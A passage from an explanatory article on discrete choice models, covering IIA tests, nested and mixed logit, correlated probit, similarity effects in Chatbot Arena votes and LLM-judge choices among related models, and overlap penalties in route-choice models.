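| No gas dryers, Luce model | 806 | – | 602 |
| No gas dryers, nested logit with λ = 0.364 | 907 | – | 501 |

The Luce model predicts that 155 of the 362 gas owners would give up on dryers altogether, while nested logit predicts 54. The lower number is more plausible because these people had already decided that they wanted a dryer.

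Hausman and McFadden also tried a nest that makes little sense, grouping the gas dryer with having no dryer. It produced a λ of 0.405, apparently even more certain to differ from 1. A λ in the permitted range is therefore weak evidence that the nest is right. This estimate is somewhat doubtful, though, because their shortcut to save computing time gave a worse fit than the Luce model, which is a special case of nested logit.

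A missing variable can also make a Luce model fail Hausman and McFadden's test. They stress that the test checks the choice of variables as well as whether the odds are constant.

In their own simulated example, with 1,000 choices and one variable, the test rejected a true Luce model about as often as it should. Cheng and Long (2007) later used simulations to examine the three best-known tests in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, and judged those that rely on a reduced menu unsatisfactory for applied work. The results fit an earlier impression that such tests often reject constant odds when the options seem distinct, and often fail to reject them when the options are close substitutes. In *Testing for Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*, Fry and Harris (1998) ran six tests on sentencing data from British magistrates' courts and found that the result depended on which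 test and which variant they used.

Fok and Paap (2019), in *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models*, generated choices among four options from a Luce model and applied the Hausman–McFadden test at the 5% level. The test should have rejected the model 5% of the time, but it did so 15% of the time with 1,000 choices and 8% of the time with 10,000. They propose a different test that uses the two-option formula, which must hold for every pair of options under the Luce model. Four options make six pairs, more than the analyst needs to estimate the model, so the test checks whether the same parameter values fit all six.

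The new test rejected a true Luce model at the correct rate. With 1,000 choices from a nested logit, it detected the violation 80% of the time, compared with 25% for the older test after correcting for the older test's false alarms. With the same number of choices from a mixed logit, the new test detected the violation only 16% of the time.

Some of the difficulty is inherent in the question, whichever test is used. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) gives the minimum number of choices any test would need to catch every violation of a given size on any menu. With *n* options, this minimum grows roughly like the square root of 2^*n*, so it about doubles with every two extra options. Twenty options make more than a million menus, and constant odds could fail on some of them and hold on the rest.

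Testing for independence of irrelevant alternatives is much easier if the menus are restricted. For choices between pairs, the minimum sample size that Seshadri and Ugander derive grows in proportion to the number of options. But a test on pairs alone would miss the red bus problem, which appears only when the car and both buses are on the same menu.

A planner who already suspects that two buses are duplicates is in a better position than these results suggest, because she knows which options to test. If travellers like all three vehicles equally, she needs to find out whether the car's share when all three are available is closer to a third or a half, and a sample of a hundred travellers is usually enough to tell.

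## How do mixed logit and correlated errors handle similarity?

Mixed logit allows preferences to vary between people, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which options belong together, as they do in nested logit. A traveller who hates driving will take whichever bus is running, while one who loves driving will rarely take any. A new bus therefore draws most of its passengers from the old one.

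### Averaging over people

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, define mixed logit as a Luce model averaged over a distribution of tastes:

P(*a* from *M*) = ∫ *L*(*a*; θ) *f*(θ) dθ, where *L*(*a*; θ) = exp(*R*(*a*; θ)) / Σ exp(*R*(*b*; θ)).

Here θ lists one person's tastes, such as how much they mind a minute's delay, and *f* gives how common each θ is. *R*(*a*; θ) is the reward a person with those tastes gets from *a*, and *L* is the Luce formula with β = 1. If there are a few types of people, the integral is a weighted average. If tastes vary continuously, the integral usually has no simple solution, so a computer draws perhaps 250 values of θ, applies the Luce formula to each and averages the results.

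In the model, each person's odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on the other options available, but the odds for the whole population do. If option *y* becomes slightly better for everyone, the probability of choosing *x* falls at the rate ∫ *L*(*x*; θ) *L*(*y*; θ) *f*(θ) dθ. This rate is large when the people who are likely to choose *x* are also likely to choose *y*. Options that share an attribute only some people value appeal to the same people, so they compete more with each other than the Luce model predicts.

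Suppose half the travellers get 3 more units of reward from the car than from a bus, and the other half get 3 more from a bus. When only the blue bus runs, 95% of the first group and 5% of the second drive, so the car's overall share is 50%. Adding an identical red bus lowers those percentages to 91% and 2%, and the car's share to 46.7%. Only about 12% of the red bus's passengers come from the car, compared with half in the Luce model. These numbers depend on how strongly the two groups disagree.

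| Gap in reward between car and bus | Car against one bus | Car against two buses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.366 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.467 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

For mixed logit to handle similarity, people have to differ in their taste for something that separates cars from buses. Varying only β from person to person, as *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) does for language-model training, would not help here, because three equally good options each get a third of the choices at any β.

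### The copy still gets its own draw

The car still loses some share because each person's utility for each option includes an independent random part. For someone who prefers the car by 3 units, a second bus adds another random draw that could outweigh the preference. With 20 identical buses, about half of these people would take a bus, and the car's overall share would fall to 25%.

Lu and Saito (2022), in *Mixed Logit and Pure Characteristics Models*, prove that every mixed logit has this fault, whatever the distribution of tastes. As the bus company repaints the red bus to match the blue one, the car's share should approach its share against the blue bus alone, but in a mixed logit it approaches something lower. This is because, for every θ, the near-copy adds a positive term to the denominator of the Luce formula and so reduces that person's probability of driving, which lowers the average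 across people too.

This is consistent with McFadden and Train's best-known result, that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. Their theorem requires the options to be distinct and excludes menus on which two options become indistinguishable in the limit. It also assumes that utility is a continuous function of the options' attributes and the person's characteristics, that ties have zero probability, and that menus have a maximum size. Under these conditions, for any permitted error, there is a single mixed logit whose choice probabilities are within that error of the true ones on every menu the theorem covers.

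As the table shows, increasing the gap makes tastes count for more and the independent draws for less, so the car's share against two buses can get arbitrarily close to a half. However, no finite gap is enough for every menu. At a gap of 5, the second bus lowers the car's share by only half a percentage point, but about 150 identical buses would still attract about half of the car lovers. Lu and Saito prove that no sequence of mixed logits can, in general, become accurate on all menus at the same rate, and they note that close approximations often need parameters that grow without limit.

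McFadden and Train acknowledge that the theorem doesn't tell an analyst which distribution of tastes to use or how many functions of the attributes to include. It also doesn't guarantee that data will determine the parameters or that the estimates will stay finite. They do cite simulations in which fairly simple distributions captured complicated patterns of taste. But even if a good approximation exists, the mixed logit that a planner fitted to last year's menus may not correctly predict what happens when a red bus is added.

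### Substitution that the model rules out

Most applications make reward a weighted sum of a few recorded attributes and let the weights vary. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) identifies when such models can approximate every random utility model on a fixed set of options. In general, the number of attributes must be at least the number of options minus one.

For example, three cameras might differ only in price, which also stands for quality, so some people's reward rises with price and other people's falls. Anyone who prefers the middle camera to the cheap one must then like the expensive one even more, so nobody ranks the middle camera first. The analyst can add a bonus for the middle camera, but the bonus is the same for everyone, so the model still cannot represent a population in which that camera is some people's clear favourite and other people's last choice.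 Adding the square of the price as a second attribute solves the problem for three cameras, but a hundred cameras would require 99 attributes.

The paper applies the result to DVD sales, using four products with two recorded characteristics. The usual mixed logit could not closely approximate half of the 24 possible rankings. No distribution of tastes the researchers tried produced much substitution between the first and third products, or between the second and fourth. The model therefore could not have represented buyers who regarded the first and third as near-duplicates.

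The marketing researcher Thomas Steenburgh criticised another restriction, which he called the invariant proportion of substitution. Suppose a coach competes with a fast, expensive train and a slow, cheap bus. One would expect a faster coach to attract train passengers and a cheaper coach to attract bus passengers. In the Luce model, both improvements work only by raising the coach's reward, so the same proportion of new passengers comes from the train in both cases. Nested logit has the same restriction. Mixed logit relaxes it for the population, because a fare cut and a faster journey appeal to different people, but it still holds for each person in the model.

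Lu and Saito add a restriction that concerns similarity. Suppose 10% of travellers choose a slow, cheap bus over an express. The company then slows the express and cuts its fare until the two services nearly match. If reward is a weighted sum of speed and fare and there are no independent draws, the slow bus keeps its 10%, since anyone who prefers the slow bus to the original express also prefers it to a service in between. In many other models, the slow bus loses passengers as the express becomes more like it. In a mixed logit, its share rises to a half, because the independent draws split travellers evenly between two services that offer the same reward. In a simulated example, Lu and Saito found that up to a fifth of all possible menus violated the expected pattern.

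### Letting the random parts move together

A model can also give everyone the same tastes and make the random parts of similar options' utilities rise and fall together. For example, a dislike of crowds lowers the utility of both buses. In a correlated probit, these random parts follow a joint normal distribution with a separate correlation for each pair of options.

Let the car and both buses have an average utility of 0 and a variance of 1. The buses' random parts have a correlation of ρ, and the car's is independent of both. The traveller drives if the car beats the blue bus and also beats the red one, so both differences in utility must be positive. Each difference has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1 + ρ, which makes their correlation (1 + ρ)/2. A standard result for the normal distribution then gives

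P(car) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / 2π.

| Correlation between the buses (ρ) | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.385 | 0.308 |
| 0.9 | 0.449 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

At ρ = 1, the two buses have the same random error, so adding the second leaves the car's share at a half. At ρ = 0.9, the difference between the buses still has a standard deviation of 0.45, so travellers gain something from having both available, and the car loses share. The correlation has to reach about 0.996 before the car's share is within a percentage point of a half.

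The correlations are hard to estimate. Ten options need 44 numbers to describe how their random parts vary together, and computing the choice probabilities generally requires simulation. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that learning the correlations requires choices among three options, because choices between two cannot reveal them. A bus that has never run has no choice data, so the analyst has to set its correlation with the blue bus by judgement or by a rule.

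One such rule makes the correlation depend on how close two options are in their measured attributes. In Lu and Saito's example, the random part of an option's utility is a continuous function of those attributes. As the red bus's attributes approach the blue bus's, their random parts converge, and the car's share moves smoothly towards what it would be against a single bus. The forecast then depends on which attributes the analyst measures. If colour is one of them, two buses that differ only in colour are some distance apart.

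### What a redundant product is worth

Economists noticed the leftover independent draws mainly because they use choice models to value new products. In the earlier example, where a unit of reward is worth 10 minutes of travel time, the Luce model values an identical red bus at 4.1 minutes per traveller. With two groups and a gap of 3, the mixed logit values it at 3.6 minutes on average. Allowing tastes to differ removes four fifths of the error in the car's share but only about an eighth of the error in the benefit. Most of the error in the benefit remains because the bus lovers now get two draws instead of one, and the model counts the better of the two as a real gain.

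Petrin (2002), in *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products*, ran into this problem when he estimated what Americans gained from the minivan, which Chrysler introduced in 1984. Bajari and Benkard (2003), in *Discrete Choice Models as Structural Models of Demand*, quote his figures. In the plain logit, the average buyer valued the option of a minivan at $7,414, although the vehicle sold for $8,722, and a tenth of consumers would have paid more than $20,000 for it. Even with random tastes, several percent would have paid that much. Petrin then required the model to match survey data, such as the average family size of minivan buyers. The estimated benefits fell a good deal because the model could attribute more choices to families wanting space and fewer to large random draws.

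Bajari and Benkard examine what happens as the number of products grows. In models based on the Gumbel distribution, including mixed logit, no product ever gets a perfect substitute. If a traveller can choose among a thousand identical buses and the one with the highest random draw is withdrawn, the traveller loses, on average, the equivalent of 10 minutes, and adding another million buses would not reduce the loss. If the random parts are normally distributed instead, the gap between the best draw and the next best shrinks towards zero as products are added, which is an argument for probit when there are many products. Both kinds of model imply that everybody, including people who don't eat breakfast, will buy a breakfast cereal if there are enough varieties.

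Ackerberg and Rysman (2002), in *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete Choice Models*, keep the random draws but let the data determine how much each new product adds. In one version, the draws belong to shops and not to products. If a new product takes over shelf space from existing ones, the number of draws need not rise. The correction multiplies each product's weight by a power of the number of products. Applied to a car and *n* identical buses, it gives

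P(car) = 1 / (1 + *n*^(1 + γ)).

At γ = 0 this is the Luce model, and at γ = −1 the car's share stays at one half however many buses there are. The analyst estimates γ by comparing places where people have different numbers of options. In a second version, the random parts vary less as the number of products grows. Ackerberg and Rysman justify this by suggesting that the first cereals differed in taste and healthiness, while later ones may differ only in the colour of the box.

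For identical buses, the formula gives the same shares as a nested logit with λ = 1 + γ. Its advantage is that γ affects only what happens when the number of products changes, whereas λ also determines how people respond to prices. Ackerberg and Rysman imagine a fast-food chain with half the market and two outlets. A rival takes over one outlet and sells identical food at the same price, and each chain ends up with a quarter of the market. Customers go to the nearest outlet, so a small price cut would move only some of them. But a nested logit fitted to these shares gives λ = 0, which implies that the smallest price cut would win every customer from the other chain. When they simulated data of this kind, the nested logit estimates implied that a 1% price rise would reduce a product's sales by about 32%, when the true figure was 1.2%.

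They also studied the use of 428 Yellow Pages telephone directories in areas where households had between one and eight to choose from. In the standard logit, going from one directory to eight raised consumers' benefit by more than 400%. The increase was 145% in the version with shared outlets and 109% in the version with shrinking random parts. These results support a large correction, but its exact size is uncertain. The estimated adjustments in the first version were all smaller than their standard errors, and both versions implied that some additional directories made consumers worse off.

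A more drastic remedy is to remove the independent draws. In *The Pure Characteristics Demand Model* (Berry and Pakes, 2007), consumers care only about a finite set of characteristics that does not grow with the number of products. Adding a red bus with the same characteristics as the blue one then takes no travellers from the car and makes nobody better off. But if the red bus is a minute slower and otherwise identical, the model predicts that nobody who values time will take it, which is probably too extreme. Ackerberg and Rysman object that new products sometimes differ in ways that no earlier product did, and they warn that these models can be harder to estimate.

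The best way to treat the random part of utility depends on what it represents. Bajari and Benkard say it may reflect product features that the analyst has not recorded, unrecorded differences between people, errors in the data, a wrong formula for utility, or consumers' imperfect knowledge of what is available. If a commuter takes the red bus because she did not know about the blue one, the model needs to predict her choice, but an economist should not count her random draw as a benefit.

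### Different people or similar options

The expected shares for the car and the two buses have two possible explanations. Half the town may always drive while the other half always takes a bus. Or everyone may be alike, with a shared influence such as the weather making both buses more or less appealing each morning. Mixed logit is usually used to model the first situation and correlated probit the second, but either model can represent either situation. A mixed logit can describe a single person whose tastes change from day to day, and a probit's random terms can represent lasting differences between people.

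McFadden and Train encounter this ambiguity in a survey in which 4,654 people each chose among six vehicles, some of them electric or powered by natural gas. The estimated taste for vehicle size averaged 1.4, with a standard deviation of 7.5. They suspect that standard deviations this large reflect unrecorded features that similar vehicles share, as well as differences in taste.

Data with only one choice per person give weak evidence even that tastes differ. McFadden and Train simulated samples of 1,000 choices from two equal groups and tested for differences in taste at the 5% level. When the groups differed only in how much they valued one attribute, the test detected the difference 8% of the time, barely above the 5% expected if tastes were the same. When each group cared about a different attribute, the test detected the difference 40% of the time.

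Changes in the menu help show which options are close substitutes. Petrin gives an example of three cars, two roomy and one cramped, that each have a third of the market. If one roomy car disappears and the other's share rises to two thirds, the missing car's buyers evidently wanted space. But a correlated probit with identical consumers could produce the same result, so this doesn't establish that consumers' tastes differ.

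Repeated choices by the same people can distinguish between the explanations. In the example with a gap of 3 and only one bus running, someone who drives on Monday has a 91% chance of driving on Tuesday. If everyone is alike and the random parts are new each morning, the chance is 50%.

The distinction matters most for predictions about individuals. Suppose a traveller drives on half of all mornings when only the blue bus runs. In a mixed logit where each person's tastes are fixed, the traveller follows the Luce formula and drives on only a third of mornings once the red bus arrives. In a correlated probit with ρ near 1, the traveller still drives on half. Both models could fit the town's overall shares equally well. Gerrits and Akkerman accordingly describe mixed logit as relaxing constant odds at the population level.

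Differences between people cannot fully explain the similarity effect, since Tversky found it in the repeated choices of individuals. Among commuters, though, lasting differences probably explain a large part of it, because some own cars and others do not. To measure that part, a researcher would need to follow the same travellers before and after the red bus arrives. If the town's odds between the car and the blue bus change while each traveller's odds stay constant, the cause is that people differ, but if the individual odds change too, people are treating the buses as similar.

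## What do pairwise comparisons reveal about similarity?

Most of the preference data used to train chatbots comes from people comparing two answers at a time. With only two answers, a duplicate cannot take votes from a third, but similarity can still make one near-copy beat the other more often than their scores imply.

Decisiveness is how steeply the odds in a two-option comparison rise with the difference in the options' scores. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that decisiveness is the same for every pair, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If *a* beats *b* at odds of 2 to 1 and *b* beats *c* at 3 to 1, then *a* should beat *c* at 6 to 1. A researcher can therefore predict the odds between two options from their results against other options, and check whether near-copies give more lopsided results than predicted.

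### Why shared errors sharpen a comparison

Suppose each option's total value is its score *s* plus a normally distributed random part ε. The random parts all have variance σ², and those of *a* and *b* have correlation ρ. Option *a* wins if *s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*) + ε(*a*) − ε(*b*) is above zero. The variance of ε(*a*) − ε(*b*) is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ),

because whatever the two random parts have in common cancels. The probability that *a* wins is therefore

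P(*a* over *b*) = Φ((*s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*)) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ)))),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. If unrelated options have correlation ρ₀, a given gap in scores counts *k* times as much between *a* and *b* as it does between unrelated options, with

*k* = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ)).

The table takes ρ₀ as zero and gives the better option an advantage of half of σ.

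| Correlation (ρ) | Decisiveness (*k*) | Better option wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 69% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 76% |
| 0.96 | 5 | 96% |

If the two options have equal scores, each wins half the time whatever their correlation, because *k* then multiplies a score difference of zero. A vote between two identical buses therefore gives no information about how similar they are.

Bakshi and colleagues use the logistic version of this model, in which the log-odds are *k* times the difference in scores. For two options in the same nest of a nested logit, *k* is 1/λ.

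### Early experiments and differing tastes

Psychologists noticed these sharper comparisons decades ago. In 1969 Amos Tversky and Edward Russo studied similarity in choices between two options. Their approach measures how hard a comparison is by the share of people who pick the worse option, so it requires knowing which option is better. For example, people asked which of two rectangles is larger should make fewer mistakes when the rectangles have the same shape.

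In 1971 David Rumelhart and James Greeno tested Luce's formula against Frank Restle's, using choices between celebrities who were politicians, athletes or film stars. Restle's formula described the choices better. That formula, which elimination by aspects also uses for pairs, ignores shared features. For example, if one option's features have a total weight of 6, the other's have a total of 5, and they share none, it predicts that people will choose the first 55% of the time. If they share features with a total weight of 4, only 2 and 1 remain, and the prediction rises to 67%.

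Such models have the general form P(*a* over *b*) = *F*((*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)) / *d*(*a*, *b*)), where *u* is how good an option is, *d* is how hard the two are to compare, and *F* is an increasing function. In the normal model above, *d* is the standard deviation of ε(*a*) − ε(*b*). Like a distance, it satisfies *d*(*a*, *c*) ≤ *d*(*a*, *b*) + *d*(*b*, *c*). So if *a* is easy to compare with *b*, and *b* with *c*, then *a* can't be very hard to compare with *c*.

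*A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) describes a measure of difficulty that can break this rule. It points out that distant outcomes may be easy to compare and nearby ones hard to rank.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) tests the rule on two existing datasets. In one, 31 people chose between every pair of 17 snacks. In the other, people judged which of two distorted images looked more like the original. Suppose *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*. If all comparisons are equally hard, strong stochastic transitivity requires *a*'s win rate against *c* to be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates. If difficulty behaves like a distance, *a*'s win rate against *c* must be higher than the smaller of the two, unless all three are equal. If difficulty can take any value, *a* only has to beat *c* at least half the time.

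| Assumption | Snack trios that violate it | Image trios that violate it | Random percentages that violate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons equally hard | 41.8% | 29.8% | 75% |
| Difficulty behaves like a distance | 10.7% | 3.4% | 50% |
| Difficulty can take any value | 4.0% | 0.9% | 25% |
| All comparisons equally hard, but tastes differ | 0% | 0.1% | 33% |

The first three rows suggest that the difficulty of a comparison varies and mostly behaves like a distance, but they treat the pooled choices as one typical person's. The last row gives a simpler explanation, that people's tastes differ. In the snack data, KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat beat Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. This could be because two chocolate snacks are easier to compare with each other than with fruit. The same percentages would also result if some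 people always wanted chocolate, others always wanted fruit, and most preferred KitKat to M&M's, even if nobody found any comparison hard.

A separate task supports this explanation. People compared Fruit Snacks and M&M's with a reference chocolate bar, ten times each. Nine of the 31 people always said they preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and never said they preferred M&M's to it. Six gave the opposite answers every time.

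Si also proves that, with five or fewer options, differing tastes alone can produce any pattern that differing tastes and distance-like difficulty can produce together. Pooled choices among so few options therefore cannot show that distance-like difficulty affected them. They could show difficulty that does not behave like a distance, for instance if *a* beat *b* 90% of the time, *b* beat *c* 90% of the time and *a* beat *c* only 60% of the time. No trio of snacks required that explanation, although 31 people are a small sample.

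### Votes between related language models

Bakshi and colleagues looked for sharper comparisons in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Language models come in families of near-copies, such as dated versions of one model or large and small models of the same generation. Before looking at the votes, the researchers labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then estimated the models' scores together with one multiplier *k* for each kind of relationship.

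Excluding ties and pairs with few votes left 1.14 million votes. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as votes between unrelated models (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of the same model (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from the same lab (1.01 to 1.19). A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. For example, the larger of two Llama 3 models from Meta beat the smaller in 64.7% of their 7,797 untied votes, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against shared opponents.

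If the random parts of unrelated models are uncorrelated, these multipliers correspond to correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. The true correlations are probably higher, because even unrelated language models learn from much of the same text. If unrelated models have a correlation of 0.3, the figures become 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44.

Timing does not seem to explain the result. Arena shows new models heavily just after launch, often against their predecessors, but the multipliers hardly changed when each model had a separate score for every week. Unrelated models launched within a fortnight of each other also had a multiplier of 0.99. Despite the large number of votes, the evidence for versions is limited because it comes from only 17 pairs of models.

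A release of 135,634 votes from 2025, on 53 newer models, gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together, these differ from 1 by more than chance would explain, but the sample is too small to show that each one does separately.

### Ties, wording and meaning

Voters can also call a tie, and they did so in 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. When they did pick a winner, they agreed more on which it was if the models were similar. A theory of limited attention would predict more random choices between similar models, which fits the extra ties but not the greater agreement.

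The size of the effect depends on what the analyst does with the ties.

| Treatment of ties | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Model them as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Count half a win for each side, as Arena does | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

The multiplier for versions is the most sensitive, so the estimate of 1.37 is not settled. In the researchers' other checks on the same votes, the highest value is 1.64, which they get when they drop each model's first four weeks.

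Bakshi and colleagues also replaced the family labels with measures of how alike two models' answers were. One measure compared wording by counting shared words, with more weight on rare ones. Another compared style, meaning length and formatting such as headings and bullet points. A third compared meaning, using a separate language model that turns text into numbers. Similarity in wording was the best predictor of decisiveness in the 2025 votes, while similarity in style was the best in a 2024 sample. Similarity in meaning was the weakest of the three in both. When added to the wording measure, the family labels improved predictions very little in 2025 but still helped in 2024.

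An analyst who measures similarity only by meaning may therefore miss much of the effect. However, these are correlations, and the shared origin that makes models from one family write alike could also affect the votes in other ways.

### How much a correction helps

On 2024 votes held out of the fitting, plain scores put the log-odds between relatives about 9% too close to even. The multipliers for decisiveness roughly halved this error. The full correction, which also let relatives tie more often, predicted votes better than plain scores, but nearly all the improvement came from the ties.

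A harder test is to learn the multipliers from older votes and apply them unchanged to new models. The researchers could not establish that this improved predicted win rates, and the multipliers for families tended to overcorrect. The best single multiplier for all new relatives was about 1.1, while the estimate from older votes was 1.15 to 1.17, a difference that could be due to chance. Any gain would be small regardless, because a multiplier of 1.1 moves a typical win rate between relatives by only about one percentage point.

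The correction barely changes the leaderboard. No two versions or sizes swap places, and no model moves by more than 8 points on Arena's scale. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations based on the fitted model, 3,000 votes against various other models estimated the new version's win rate against the old one with a typical error of 2.7 percentage points, and more votes of this kind would hardly have helped. The same number of votes directly between the two versions reduced the error to 0.9 percentage points.

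### Why pairs cannot identify the correlations

The theorem by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues shows that a researcher without family labels cannot estimate a correlation for every pair in a correlated probit from the votes alone, however many votes there are. In the simplest case, all options have the same average utility. Every pair then splits evenly whatever the correlations are, so the votes contain no information about them.

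Comparing two unequal options does not reveal their correlation either. If *a* beats *b* 76% of the time, its average may be higher by σ with uncorrelated random parts, or by half of σ with a correlation of 0.75. Results against other options narrow the possibilities, but by the theorem, for three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations give exactly the same probability for every pair.

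A probit model with *n* options has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + *n* − 2 free parameters, because only differences in utility matter and the scale is arbitrary. Pairwise comparisons supply one probability for each of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is *n* − 2 too few to determine all the parameters. Bakshi and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating only three multipliers for relationships they had fixed in advance.

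Choices among three options supply the missing information. When *b* beats *c*, either *b* is the best of the three or the order is *a*, *b*, *c*. Therefore

P(*a* > *b* > *c*) = P(*b* over *c*) − P(*b* is the best of the three),

and a researcher who knows how people choose from pairs and from trios can work out the probability of all six possible rankings. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these six probabilities determine the averages and correlations for three options, once the arbitrary scale is fixed. For a larger set, they solve each trio separately and use the pairs that trios share to put everything on one scale. In the bus example, the car's share on the full menu rises from a third to a half as the correlation between the buses rises, so that share reveals the correlation.

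The required number of observations grows roughly with the square of the number of options, because each pair has to appear in enough trios. The theoretical guarantee also weakens steeply if some rankings are rare.

### What best-of-three data add in practice

To test the method, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues gave a model one person's ranking of four items and asked it to predict which of two other items the person would prefer. On artificial data with equal averages and strong correlations, a probit trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. The Luce model and a probit trained on pairs were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

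The advantage mostly disappeared on real ratings and rankings of sushi, jokes and films.

| Data | Luce model | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi that every participant ranked | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix films with at least 150,000 ratings | 61% | 56% | 61% |
| MovieLens films with at least 50,000 ratings | 59% | 55% | 59% |

The probit trained on pairs did worse than the Luce model, probably because it can learn correlations that do not exist. Training it on best-of-three data fixed this, but it still seldom beat the Luce model. The researchers attribute this to large differences in average popularity. If most people agree that one film is better, a model can predict most choices without knowing which films are alike. On the sushi data, with only three training observations per person, the Luce model led by 64% to 62%.

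Correlations matter more for deciding what to offer. The researchers used each model to choose the two kinds of sushi that would leave customers best off. The Luce model picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, the two most popular kinds, but these appeal to many of the same people. The probit trained on best-of-three choices replaced one tuna with sea urchin, which people tend to love or hate. More customers then found their favourite on the menu.

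### Three answers at a time

Arena never shows three answers together, so Bakshi and colleagues created three-answer menus and used language models as judges. Eight models answered 200 prompts. Four other models, each from a different lab, then picked the best of two or three anonymous answers, making 138,400 judgments. The researchers compared the odds of a judge picking an outsider's answer over one family member's answer when the third answer came from a relative of that family member and when it came from an unrelated model of similar strength. Under the Luce model, the odds should be the same in both cases.

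Averaged over the judges, including the relative raised the log-odds in the outsider's favour by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), so the relative took more choices from its near-copy than from the outsider. But the effect is small. If all three answers were equally good and two were exact copies, we would expect the outsider to get half the choices, which is a rise of 0.69 in the log-odds. A rise of 0.10 gives the outsider about 36%, compared with 33% under the Luce model.

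Part of even this small effect may come from differences between prompts. Two related models tend to do well or badly on the same prompts. Where both do badly, the outsider wins whichever of them is present, and on the other prompts they compete mainly with each other. Pooling the prompts can then produce a similarity effect even if the judges follow the Luce model on every prompt, just as pooling commuters with different tastes can. When the researchers compared odds within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, and its interval included zero. Two of the four judges still showed a clear shift of 0.12. Another judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, showed the reverse when the related models were two sizes of one model, with the larger one taking choices from the outsider.

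Human evidence comes from a survey in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. Their ratings of two versions of one model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models, as expected if the versions shared random parts. Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1 were the only pair for which the top-rated answers shifted clearly towards models outside the pair. The log-odds rose by 0.40, more than halfway to the figure for exact copies, although the interval runs from 0.08 to 0.69. Those two models were unusually similar and gave identical answers on 25 of the menus.

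## How do route-choice models discount overlapping paths?

Road networks contain far more near-duplicates than bus timetables do. Two routes across a city may differ by a single street, and every junction multiplies the number of routes. On a grid of streets, a driver going ten blocks east and ten blocks north can choose among 184,756 routes of the same length. Frejinger and Bierlaire (2007) built a test network for *Sampling of Alternatives for Route Choice Modeling* with only 38 junctions and 64 links (stretches of road between junctions), and it still has 170 routes between one origin and one destination.

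Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire (1999) restate the car-and-bus example with roads in *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions*. Suppose a commuter can take a coast road or a valley road, and the valley road splits near the end into two streets, A and B. All three routes have the same length and take the same time. As with the buses, the Luce formula gives each route a probability of 1/3. If the two streets are very short, though, one would expect about 1/2 for the coast road and 1/4 for each valley route.

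### Penalties for shared length

Transport researchers usually keep the Luce formula and lower the score of any route that overlaps with others. Cascetta, Nuzzolo and colleagues (1996) did this in *A Modified Logit Route Choice Model Overcoming Path Overlapping Problem*. Their model, C-logit, subtracts a multiple of a "commonality factor" from each route's reward. For route *i* the factor is

CF(*i*) = ln Σ (*L*(*i*, *j*) / √(*L*(*i*) *L*(*j*)))^γ,

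where the sum runs over all routes *j* on the menu, *L*(*i*) is the length of route *i*, and *L*(*i*, *j*) is the length that *i* and *j* share. The constant γ is usually 1 or 2. Route *i* itself contributes 1 to the sum, so a route with no overlap has a factor of ln 1 = 0 and pays no penalty.

Cascetta and colleagues offered three versions of this factor without saying which to use. According to Frejinger and Bierlaire (2006), in *Capturing Correlation in Large-Scale Route Choice Models*, this lack of guidance led Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire to propose the path-size logit. It counts a route that shares its roads with others as only a fraction of a route:

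PS(*i*) = Σ (*l*(*a*) / *L*(*i*)) × 1/*N*(*a*).

The sum runs over the links *a* in route *i*, *l*(*a*) is the length of link *a*, and *N*(*a*) is the number of routes on the menu that use it. The model adds κ ln PS(*i*) to the route's reward, which multiplies its Luce weight by PS(*i*)^κ.

Suppose the valley routes share 90% of their length. The shared part counts half for each route and the separate street counts in full, so each has a path size of 0.9/2 + 0.1 = 0.55. The coast road's path size is 1. With κ = 1 and equal rewards, the weights are 1, 0.55 and 0.55, so the coast road has a probability of 0.476 and each valley route has 0.262.

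| Part of the valley routes' length that is shared | Coast road, Luce model | Coast road, path-size logit | Coast road, C-logit (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
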